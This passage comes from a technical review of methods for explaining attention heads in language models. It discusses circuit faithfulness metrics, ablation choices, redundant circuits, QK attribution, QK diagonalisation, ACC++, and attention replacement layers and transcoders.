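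Position-aware edge attribution patching gives every component a separate node at each position. For each pair of positions that a head connects, it replaces one value, key or query vector, recalculates the head's output, and uses a gradient to estimate the effect on the model's prediction. On a task about completing years, its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-blind circuits and were about as faithful. On the other tasks, its circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B.

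These prompts are short and regular, and particular words in them have particular roles. To handle differences in length, Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject. The score for an edge between two spans is the sum of its token-level scores, which keeps many weak contributions from falling below the pruning threshold.

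But adding up the effects of single patches can give a different result from patching the whole span at once. Each key patch goes through the softmax separately, so if a span contained the two identical keys from the earlier example, patching them one at a time could give a total of 0.16, while patching both together would give 0.90.

The choice of spans also affects the result. When a language model designed the spans without being told which tokens mattered to GPT-2, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The task depends on the last two digits, and small circuits built on these spans were less faithful than circuits built on spans that separated the last two digits from the first two. After Haklay and colleagues gave the language model a measure of each token's importance, its spans worked about as well as those designed by people.

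### What a proof has to assume

Small contributions are also a problem if the aim is to prove what a model does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would lower accuracy most, which amounts to a worst-case ablation. A better explanation should leave less to assume, and so allow a shorter proof of a higher minimum.

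Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which the models do with 99.9% accuracy. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
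| Split the model into its attention and output paths and check each exhaustively | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the head works | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the error terms | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The explanation makes the proof much shorter but weakens the guarantee, even though the models haven't changed. One reason is that small errors add up in the worst case. The matrix that determines where the head attends is almost exactly rank 1, with a main part around 620 times as large as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that produce it and assumed that the errors combined as harmfully as possible, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They call this problem "compounding structureless noise" and suspect that there is often no short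 explanation for why such errors cancel in practice.

An average over many tokens relies on this kind of cancellation. Suppose an explanation gets each token's contribution wrong by about 0.1, in unrelated directions. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the typical error is about $0.1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.003. A proof that can't rule out all the errors being in the same direction has to allow for 0.1, about 30 times as much. Frozen denominators and averaged kernels leave many small errors like these, so a good explanation of GPT-2's contextual heads could easily have a proven error bound that is too loose to be useful.

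*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. For averaging heads, however, a weak guarantee may result more from the worst-case assumption than from a flaw in the explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates would suit averaging heads much better, but they would not be proofs.

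### The score depends on the ablation

Most researchers test circuits by ablation rather than proof, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or connections
- what value to put in their place
- which token positions to ablate
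- whether to destroy or restore the behaviour
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

Their main example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. In the original test, it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Other reasonable ways of running the test give scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, and ablating at every token position lowered it. The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after calculating the percentage. Scores vary widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average is good partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

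Miller and colleagues also examined a transformer compiled from a program, so they knew its correct circuit. The model uses a single averaging head to compute the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of the head's inputs contains only the position of each token. Replacing that input with its value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text, so this test leaves the connection out of the circuit. Replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so this test includes the connection. Three automatic methods had previously appeared to get the circuit partly wrong, but all three recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit that matched their type of ablation.

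Patching only traces the effects of differences between texts, so it can easily miss a broad head, whose output hardly varies between similar texts. If tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the averages of two 1,000-token texts typically differ by about 0.045 standard deviations of a single token's contribution. A researcher who swaps the output of GPT-2's contextual heads between two British texts may see no effect and conclude that the heads don't matter, while swapping between a British and an American text could show an effect. Setting the output to zero would also remove the information the texts share, but it could push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

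*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found an extreme case of this sensitivity in real models, where setting neurons to zero and resampling their activations from other inputs led to completely conflicting conclusions about the same neurons.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also allows many circuits to pass the same test. In the example with 100 identical keys, one can keep any 50, mask the rest, and still get an output of 0.82, or 91% of the original. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose those 50. If the keys are removed one at a time, the first look harmless and the last few look essential, although all are identical. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the output of one widely used search method depends on the order in which it tests edges.

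In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1), they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

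These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as incompatible even if they carry out the same algorithm in slightly different sets of neurons. The networks also contain no attention. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, but that network is still very different from a language model.

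Later work suggests the problem persists in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. As the number of possible circuits grows, different sets of edges inevitably add up to nearly the same output, and the small differences don't matter if the model favours its answer by a large enough margin. In real models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternative circuits more often for uncertain answers than for confident ones.

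It is less clear whether the alternatives are different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but found that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. When the keys are identical, the alternatives don't matter, because "the head averages these 100 tokens" covers them all. It would therefore be a mistake to present one surviving set of 50 as the mechanism.

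*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a minimal example of how a better test can help. A network copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, as does a circuit containing only B, or one containing both. The two one-node circuits tie for smallest. But if we set A to 0 while the input is 1, the full network still outputs 1, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network under every such intervention. Most search methods look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output, which is the wrong one when parts are redundant.

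### What it costs to test groups

The most direct remedy is *joint ablation*, which removes all the tokens that might substitute for one another together. In the earlier example, it gives the correct 0.90. But a head with 1,000 key positions has 499,500 pairs and about $10^{301}$ groups, so researchers can't test them all and need a hypothesis about which tokens belong together. Masking a large group also shifts its attention weight to the remaining tokens. If what remains is an attention sink, the head writes almost nothing. If it is a few unimportant tokens, the head may produce output it never produces in ordinary use, and the measured effect then combines the lost information with the new error.

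Resampling avoids the second problem. A researcher could replace the British spellings in a text with American ones instead of masking them, which keeps the number of tokens the same and the softmax denominator roughly the same. But each replacement tests something narrower, so the experiment needs many of them, from texts that differ in the right respect. The replacements may also change the head's attention. To separate that effect from the change in what the tokens contribute, the researcher has to run the experiment twice, once with the original attention weights held fixed.

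Treating a group of positions as one node makes the circuit much easier to read, but it hides any differences within the group, including contributions that cancel. The spans that Haklay and colleagues use must be made up of consecutive tokens and appear in the same order in every example. That suits a sentence template but not most averaging heads, whose relevant tokens (opening brackets, digits, British spellings) can occur anywhere in a text. A useful group for these heads would need to contain tokens that share a property, and researchers would need to identify that property before running the experiment.

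## Can features explain why a head attends where it does?

Features are natural candidates for a property that scattered tokens share. Attribution graphs already use features, but they hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why a head attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say this makes the graphs useless for many prompts, because where the head attends is what most needs explaining. They try to explain it by breaking down each attention score in terms of features at the query and key positions.

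### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the residual stream vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\, d_m + \beta + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $f_m(i)$ is the activation of feature $m$, $d_m$ is its direction, $\beta$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error. With $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the attention score is $x_i^{\top} M x_j$. Substituting for both vectors and multiplying out gives

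$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{m,n} f_m(i) f_n(j)\, d_m^{\top} M d_n}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_n f_n(j)\, \beta^{\top} M d_n}_{\text{query bias}} + \underbrace{\sum_m f_m(i)\, d_m^{\top} M \beta + \beta^{\top} M \beta}_{\text{key bias}} + \text{errors} .$$

Kamath and colleagues call this *QK attribution*. Each feature pair links a property of the query to a property of the key, such as "the current word is Mary" and "the previous word was Mary". The query-bias terms raise or lower the scores of certain keys whatever the query is. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 feature pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. The terms always add up to the score, so only an intervention can show whether the large ones matter.

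Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge between features several layers apart can run through any chain of heads in between. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. They can then calculate each head's share of an edge, called its *head loading*. But effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only on the exact prompt being studied.

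### Aunt Sally again

In the original graph for the Aunt Sally prompt, "Sally" features at the first mention connect directly to the output "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found a small set of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that carry this connection, and listed the largest terms in the heads' attention scores. The heads seem to search both for any name and specifically for the name of an aunt or uncle.

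To test this, they selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally". They changed these features only where the heads compute their attention scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. After this change, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend.

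It is less clear how much any one head contributes. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to steer so many heads because backup heads in later layers compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many.

The previous-token step also seems to differ from the standard account, in which a head attends to the preceding word whatever it is. In this example, most of the attention score came from a "first name" feature at "Sally" matching a "title preceding a name" feature at "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, so they can't yet explain how the head would choose the right title in a text with several.

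Even a lookup can depend on several independent matches. Suppose the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt stops after the second "Aunt Mary". "Mary" matches "token after Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" separately matches itself. "Mary" hardly interacts with "name of aunt/uncle", so describing the score takes at least two pairs of directions, which means its rank is at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of interaction contribute.

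### Heads that check a statement

QK attribution is most useful when the same information could travel through different heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it did. The "Yes" came from a feature for plausible properties, and the "No" from a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from "banana", and the small differences in that input didn't explain why only one of them became active.

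Different heads carried the input in each case. *Concordance heads* attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and *discordance heads* do so when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" does the opposite.

Kamath and colleagues intervened on the prompt about a yellow banana by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of even one of these heads could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the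 statement.

The same heads also seem to check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature at "23" for numbers spaced five apart matches "5" in the concordance heads. If the prompt has 6 instead of 5, the signs reverse. Kamath and colleagues again found no clear evidence that the model calculates the sum before checking it. They regard the account as preliminary and don't know how many kinds of properties these heads can check.

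The method only partly explains how a model answers multiple-choice questions. In one example, the model is asked when World War II ended, and option B is 1945. The model attends to B's tokens because they carry a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer by weakening this feature at B and adding it at A or C. But they couldn't determine how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

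### From a score to a pattern

In these cases, a head attends to one word or a short phrase, and a large term in the score is usually a good clue to why. With diffuse attention, the size of a term can be misleading, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels. That includes all the key-bias terms in the decomposition, even if they are the largest. (With rotary embeddings, $M$ changes with distance, so these terms differ between positions and can affect the pattern.)

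The following example uses invented numbers for a query at the word "total" and three keys.

| Term | "7" | "42" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key bias | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "total" with "number" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Error | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Attention weight | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The largest term in each key's list has no effect on the attention pattern. Scores computed from the features and biases are all within about 15% of the true scores, but they give weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, with "the" at half its true weight. Errors of this size would hardly matter in a lookup where one key's score is 10 higher than the rest, but they can determine the order of scores that are nearly equal.

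A better measure is how much a term varies between keys. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) rates each head or MLP that contributes to a score by the standard deviation of its contributions across all the keys. A contribution that is the same for every key gets a rating of zero, which removes the key-bias problem. But a standard deviation doesn't distinguish one large exception from many small differences. If a component adds 5 to one score out of 1,000 and nothing to the rest, the standard deviation is 0.16. If the scores are otherwise equal, that one key gets 13% of the attention. Small random differences with the same standard deviation would leave the attention pattern almost flat. Chen and colleagues tested their method only on indirect object identification, where the relevant heads mostly look up names.

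If a head attends evenly to 1,000 tokens, a list of terms for one key can't explain why all 1,000 scores are nearly equal. The reason may be simple, as in Gao and colleagues' bracket counter, where every term is small because the query is nearly zero. In another head, large terms might cancel at every key, and researchers could only find that out by comparing all the keys. With 100 active features per position, that comparison would cover ten million feature pairs for a single query.

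A head that attends to a broad category is easier to explain. If it attends to all the digits in a report, one feature pair could raise all their scores by a similar amount, so the explanation can be as short as for a lookup. But the term that produces the pattern may be half as large, which makes it harder to find among the others. Suppose 300 of 10,000 tokens are digits and the other scores are equal. The pair has to raise the digits' scores by about 5.7 to give them 90% of the weight, whereas a lookup has to raise one token's score by 11.4 to give it 90%.

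Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they explain attention scores, not the attention pattern itself. Their method lists negative terms at every key, so in principle it can show why a head ignores a token. But they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects and have to look for them by hand, which is feasible for the three options of a multiple-choice question but not for a thousand tokens.

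### Rebuilding whole patterns from paired features

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, tried to explain whole patterns directly. Their method, *QK diagonalisation*, trains two sets of features for a head, one to read its queries and the other to read its keys. Each query feature can interact with only one key feature. The reconstructed score is

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_m u_m(i)\, v_m(j),$$

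where $u_m(i)$ and $v_m(j)$ are the activations of the $m$-th pair. A softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern, and training compares it with the original head's. With 1,000 features on each side, ordinary QK attribution would allow a million pairs, but QK diagonalisation allows only 1,000. Each pair is rank 1, because it reads one direction in the query and one in the key.

Jermyn and colleagues wanted a normalised mean squared error of about 0.25 or less, with an L0 far below the number of dimensions in the head. A low L0 matters because a head's score is already a sum of one product per dimension, so a description with 128 active pairs would be no simpler than the query and key vectors of a 128-dimensional head.

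They struggled to find a version that met both conditions. In almost every variant they tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, however many features were available. When they trained on one head at a time, the other features were mostly inactive. When they trained on several heads together, half of the other features raised the scores and half lowered them, with no net effect on accuracy. Many of the induction features were easy to interpret, and some did more than match identical tokens. For example, one continued patterns of surnames, and another matched syllables starting with C or K.

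Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no reasonable number of rank-1 pairs can reproduce how attention patterns form, so they have moved on to pairs in which each side reads several directions. They present all of this as preliminary. The result fits the Aunt Mary Sue example, where even one lookup needed at least two pairs.

The training objective may also have favoured sharp attention. If a head gives all its weight to one of 1,000 tokens and the reconstruction is uniform, the squared errors in that row add up to about 1. If the head spreads its weight evenly over 100 of the tokens, the total is only 0.009. Unless the rows are normalised to count equally, learning the sharp pattern can therefore reduce the error about 110 times as much as learning the diffuse one. Features for diffuse attention could then be missing even if rank-1 pairs could represent them. Training on a measure that compares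 the weights proportionally would help distinguish between these explanations.

The same article introduces multi-token transcoders, which reuse the original heads' attention patterns and so can't explain how they form.

### Tracing one weight at a time

Another group of methods starts from the weights of the QK circuit and doesn't need a trained dictionary. The *singular value decomposition* writes the QK matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts, each with one query direction and one key direction. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of these parts, often two or three and usually no more than 20, accounted for a typical attention score in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. But they excluded diffuse attention, because they only analysed cases where a head put more than half its weight on one token, and they left out attention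 to the first token.

ACC++, from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, relaxes this restriction and takes the softmax into account. Its "signals" are what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes in one of the QK directions. To explain the attention from a query to a key, ACC++ works as follows:

1. It calculates how much each signal adds to the score of every key, not just the chosen one.
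2. It estimates each signal's effect on the chosen attention weight by gradually scaling all the scores up from zero and adding up the signal's effect along the way.
3. It removes the signals in order of their estimated effect until the weight falls below a threshold.

ACC++ removes signals at the query and at the keys separately. On the key side, it removes a signal from every position together, which is useful for broad heads. This amounts to jointly ablating every token that carries the signal, and researchers don't have to name the group in advance. In the example with 300 digits, removing a "digit" signal from all the tokens would lower each digit's weight from 0.003 to about 0.0001, and ACC++ should identify the signal as the cause.

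ACC++ does not explain uniform attention. When all the scores are zero, each of $n$ keys has a weight of $1/n$, so the estimated effects add up to $A_{ij} - 1/n$. ACC++ therefore only explains why a weight differs from $1/n$, and in a uniform head no weight does. Franco and colleagues set the method's threshold between $1.5/n$ and $2.5/n$, because in their data this separated the many nearly uniform weights from the unusually large ones. At $2.5/n$ in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head could spread its attention evenly over up to 399 tokens and each weight would still exceed the threshold. But ACC++ would trace the attention to each of those tokens separately, and researchers would have to notice that the 399 explanations were the same.

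ACC++ may explain very little of an attention weight that is slightly above the threshold. In a 20-token prompt, the threshold is 0.125. If a key has a weight of 0.13, the method stops once it has removed enough signals to lower the weight by 0.005, and the circuit leaves out the signals behind the remaining 0.125.

ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than its predecessor. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, it reduced the average number of edges from 7,086 to 215, and most signals used a single direction. Removing signals often changed the model's performance while barely altering the residual stream. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal, and counted a signal as interpretable if the description matched its strongest examples significantly better than random text. By this lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M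 and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The circuits don't show what caused an MLP to write a signal. The prompts are also short (those in the 2024 paper had 14 to 20 tokens), so there is no evidence yet on heads that attend to hundreds of tokens.

### What the attended tokens have in common

The most direct evidence about attention to several keys comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They studied *filter heads*, which attend to all the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Their method compares the keys that match the query with the keys that don't:

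$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\bigr] .$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are the head's query and key vectors. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups of keys have in common, as the softmax does. The trace of $\Delta C$ is the average difference in score between the groups, up to the constant that scales the scores. $\Delta C$ therefore describes the difference that affects the attention pattern, and its singular value decomposition shows which directions produce that difference.

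Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained on data with known features. It found the correct number of dimensions for each feature as long as the features fitted into the head without overlapping. They then applied it to filter heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, using 2,000 prompts with at least five items per category. The difference had rank 1 for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, so one query direction and one key direction per category were enough to describe the average difference, however many items the category contained.

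To test these directions, they swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay in the five-dimensional category space, where one item was from the requested category and the other was not. Much of the attention moved to the wrong item, far more than when they swapped the parts in five random dimensions. Some attention stayed on the correct item, so the head must also use other properties.

Other kinds of matching need more dimensions. When a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one object, some heads find the right box by the object's place in the list and by its identity. Matching by place usually took 2 or 3 dimensions, and matching by identity took 9 or 10. This supports Jermyn and colleagues' move from rank-1 pairs to larger ones. The two properties together still didn't fully explain the attention scores.

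The filter-head result shows that a head's attention to several tokens can have a short explanation. But Lee and colleagues chose heads that were known to select categories, used clean lists, and defined the categories in advance. The method needs examples of matching and non-matching keys, so researchers have to guess which property a head selects for before they can test it. A head that averages everything has no matching keys. Researchers could still run the comparison for many properties, and finding no difference for any of them would be evidence that the head's attention doesn't depend on content.

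### Rules for absence and counting

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for general rules rather than explanations of single prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and used pairs of query and key features to describe when each output feature becomes active. The simplest rules are *skip-grams*. For example, one output feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. For most features, around 100 such rules gave a good description, although the rules worked less well in later layers.

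*Absence rules* describe tokens that stop an output feature from becoming active. One feature responds to "com" after "://", except when the address contains "twitter", which draws attention away from "://" and lowers the feature's activation. Kamath and colleagues had to find this kind of inhibition by hand. Friedman and colleagues automate the search by looking for a key feature that attracts more attention than the one in the skip-gram and lowers the output feature's activation. Their figures for the share of features with such distractors range from over a quarter to a majority.

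They also tested absence rules in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting token at the start of a text. The output feature became less active with each copy. Since any added token takes some attention from the others, a comparison with neutral tokens would make the result more convincing.

*Counting rules* apply when an output feature depends on how often a token occurs, or whether one token occurs more often than another. Friedman and colleagues say these rules may require broad attention, whereas their other two types of rule assume attention to a single key. They found only a few examples of counting rules and didn't measure how well such rules predict a feature. Their main test couldn't have detected them, because a skip-gram predicts the same result whether its key token occurs once or ten times. The test also compared the strongest activations with examples where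 the feature was inactive, leaving out the intermediate values where a count would matter most.

Their main example of counting is a feature that becomes more active as "games" appears more often. It comes from head 10 in the first layer, one of the six contextual heads for which Gibson derived a running average. If Gibson's account holds for this feature, "counting" is slightly wrong, because the feature would respond to how much of the recent text is "games". Inserting unrelated words after the last "games" would test this, because the count would stay the same but the activation should fall.

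The search for rules also assumes that the key features that attract attention are the ones that affect the output. Friedman and colleagues recognise that this isn't always true. For averaging heads, it is usually false. GPT-2's contextual heads give "colour" and "color" similar attention but write very different outputs for each. A rule for such a head would need the positional kernel and a list of what each token contributes, but hardly any query–key pairs.

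## Can an attention layer be rebuilt from simpler parts?

The methods described so far mostly take the model's own heads as given, which may be part of the problem. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two unrelated jobs. Such a head's attention may look broad because it mixes several narrow behaviours. Researchers have therefore tried to train replacements for attention layers, similar to transcoders for MLPs, made of many simple units that each do one thing. Attribution graphs keep the original attention, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

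The four main designs differ in how much of the original layer they take over unexplained.

| Design | Where each unit attends | What each unit writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the layer's output | Wherever the original heads attend | One direction |
| Attention replacement layer | Learned | As few directions as possible |
| Multi-token transcoder | A learned mixture of the original heads' patterns | One direction |
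| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | Learned, but the same for groups of 64 or 128 units | One direction |

### Why several heads might share a behaviour

If a model has more attention behaviours than heads, each head can carry out several of them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) points out that later layers can still distinguish these behaviours, because a head, unlike a neuron, can write unrelated results in different directions. In attention superposition, a single behaviour is also spread over several heads.

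A toy example shows how this could let a model use fewer heads. Suppose a model has two heads and needs three kinds of lookup, for names, brackets and dates. Head 1 looks up names and dates, and head 2 looks up brackets and dates. Each head writes to a single direction of its own, with a value of 1 when it finds a match and 0 when it attends to the sink. Three neurons then each combine the two outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and set negative results to zero.

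| Lookup needed | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Name neuron, $h_1 - h_2$ | Bracket neuron, $h_2 - h_1$ | Date neuron, $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bracket | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Name and bracket | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model handles all three lookups, though neither head is dedicated to dates. As the last row shows, a name lookup and a bracket lookup at the same position look like a date lookup. The scheme works because the lookups are rare. If each is needed at 1% of positions, independently of the others, only about one date signal in a hundred is false.

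Anthropic researchers trained a toy model of this kind in 2024 and described it in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of interpretability articles. They generated five attention heads with random weights, passed their combined output through a ReLU, and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce the result. The trained heads shared the five behaviours in a geometry much like the one features form when a small network has to represent more features than it has neurons. But all five behaviours were built to have sparse attention patterns, so this model can't show whether heads share diffuse attention in the same way.

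### Features in a layer's output

Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, concatenated into one vector. A feature can therefore combine outputs from any number of heads, and the size of its direction within each head's part of the vector indicates how much that head contributes.

Kissane and colleagues tested each autoencoder by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the layer's real output. A score of 100% means the model predicts text as well as before, and 0% means it does no better than with the layer's output set to zero. In GPT-2 Small's first layer, the reconstruction used an average of three active features and scored 99%. Reconstructions of the other eleven layers used 8 to 21 and scored 76% to 90%. The researchers examined 30 features from each layer and judged 60% to 97% of them interpretable. They also tried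 one layer of Google's Gemma-2B, where the reconstruction used 90 active features and scored 75%.

Some of the features describe broad context, such as a text being about pets. But the 99% for the first layer is weak evidence about diffuse heads. Half of that layer's heads are the contextual heads whose running averages Gibson described, and three features can hardly represent an average over dozens of words. If setting the layer's output to zero does great damage, the missing 1% could include the whole contribution of those six heads.

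The estimate that 90% of heads are polysemantic comes from reading the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The method is rough, but Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case without using features. Ablating a single late head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer, both in copying digits and in completing web addresses.

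The features also helped explain a known circuit. In the indirect object task, earlier heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues had not worked out what the signal contained. The features suggested that it records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues replaced the relevant outputs with those from prompts that had different names and spacing but kept the repeated name's first appearance on the same side of "and", and 93% of the logit difference remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

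None of this explains the attention patterns, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. With the patterns fixed, however, one can divide a feature's activation exactly among heads and key positions. Jermyn and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs, which could then show the layer and position at which attention had moved information. They found this less useful than they expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph.

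### A layer of many small heads

Jermyn and colleagues' first and most ambitious design, the *attention replacement layer*, learns its own attention patterns. They trained a layer with many heads to produce the same output as the original layer from the same input, and penalised each head for complexity. The penalty they settled on was

$$\bigl(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1 .$$

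Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the combined matrices of the two circuits, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This sum tends to be small when a matrix uses few directions.

Because of the limits on $\beta$, the penalty is lower when unrelated behaviours are split across heads and when a single complex behaviour stays in one head. For example, if $\beta = 0.75$ and every direction has a strength of 1, a head that combines ten unrelated rules of the form "*keep … in mind*" needs ten directions in each circuit, so its penalty is $(10 \times 10)^{0.75}$, or about 32. Ten separate heads would have a total penalty of 10. An induction head with ten directions for matching and ten for copying also has a penalty of about 32. But any match can go with any copied word, so replacing it with rank-1 heads would take 100 of them, with a total penalty of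 100. With $\beta$ at 1/2, splitting the unrelated rules would no longer reduce the penalty, and with $\beta$ at 1, neither would keeping the induction head whole.

Some heads in the replacement layer learned single rules and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that they hadn't optimised the training well. The training was hard to scale efficiently to many heads, and they had to choose many settings without a clear measure for comparing them. They think the design could probably be made to work, but not easily.

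Some versions also penalised broad attention, which would push training towards sharp heads whatever the original layer did. So even if those versions had succeeded, they couldn't have shown that diffuse heads are made of sharp ones.

### Mixing the patterns the model already has

*Multi-token transcoders* avoid most of these difficulties by giving up on explaining the patterns. They compute each feature in three steps:

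1. An encoder calculates the feature's activation $f_m(j)$ at every key position, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.
2. The feature moves to later positions along a weighted mixture of the layer's own attention patterns. Its head loadings $\ell_{mh}$ say how much of each head's pattern to use, and they can be negative.
3. A decoder writes the result in the feature's direction $d_m$.

The predicted output at position $i$ is therefore

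$$\hat{h}_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_{j \le i} \Bigl(\sum_h \ell_{mh} A^h_{ij}\Bigr) f_m(j) .$$

The mixture can also include a pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so a feature can stay at the same position, as in an MLP.

In the toy example, loadings of 1 and −1 would isolate names, because the two heads' attention to dates cancels.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on a transformer with 18 layers. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to whatever was out of place, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked sentiment that was about to be negated, and changed sign when the negation came. Many attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for, but suggest they may detect changes from one token to the next, as an edge detector does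 in an image.

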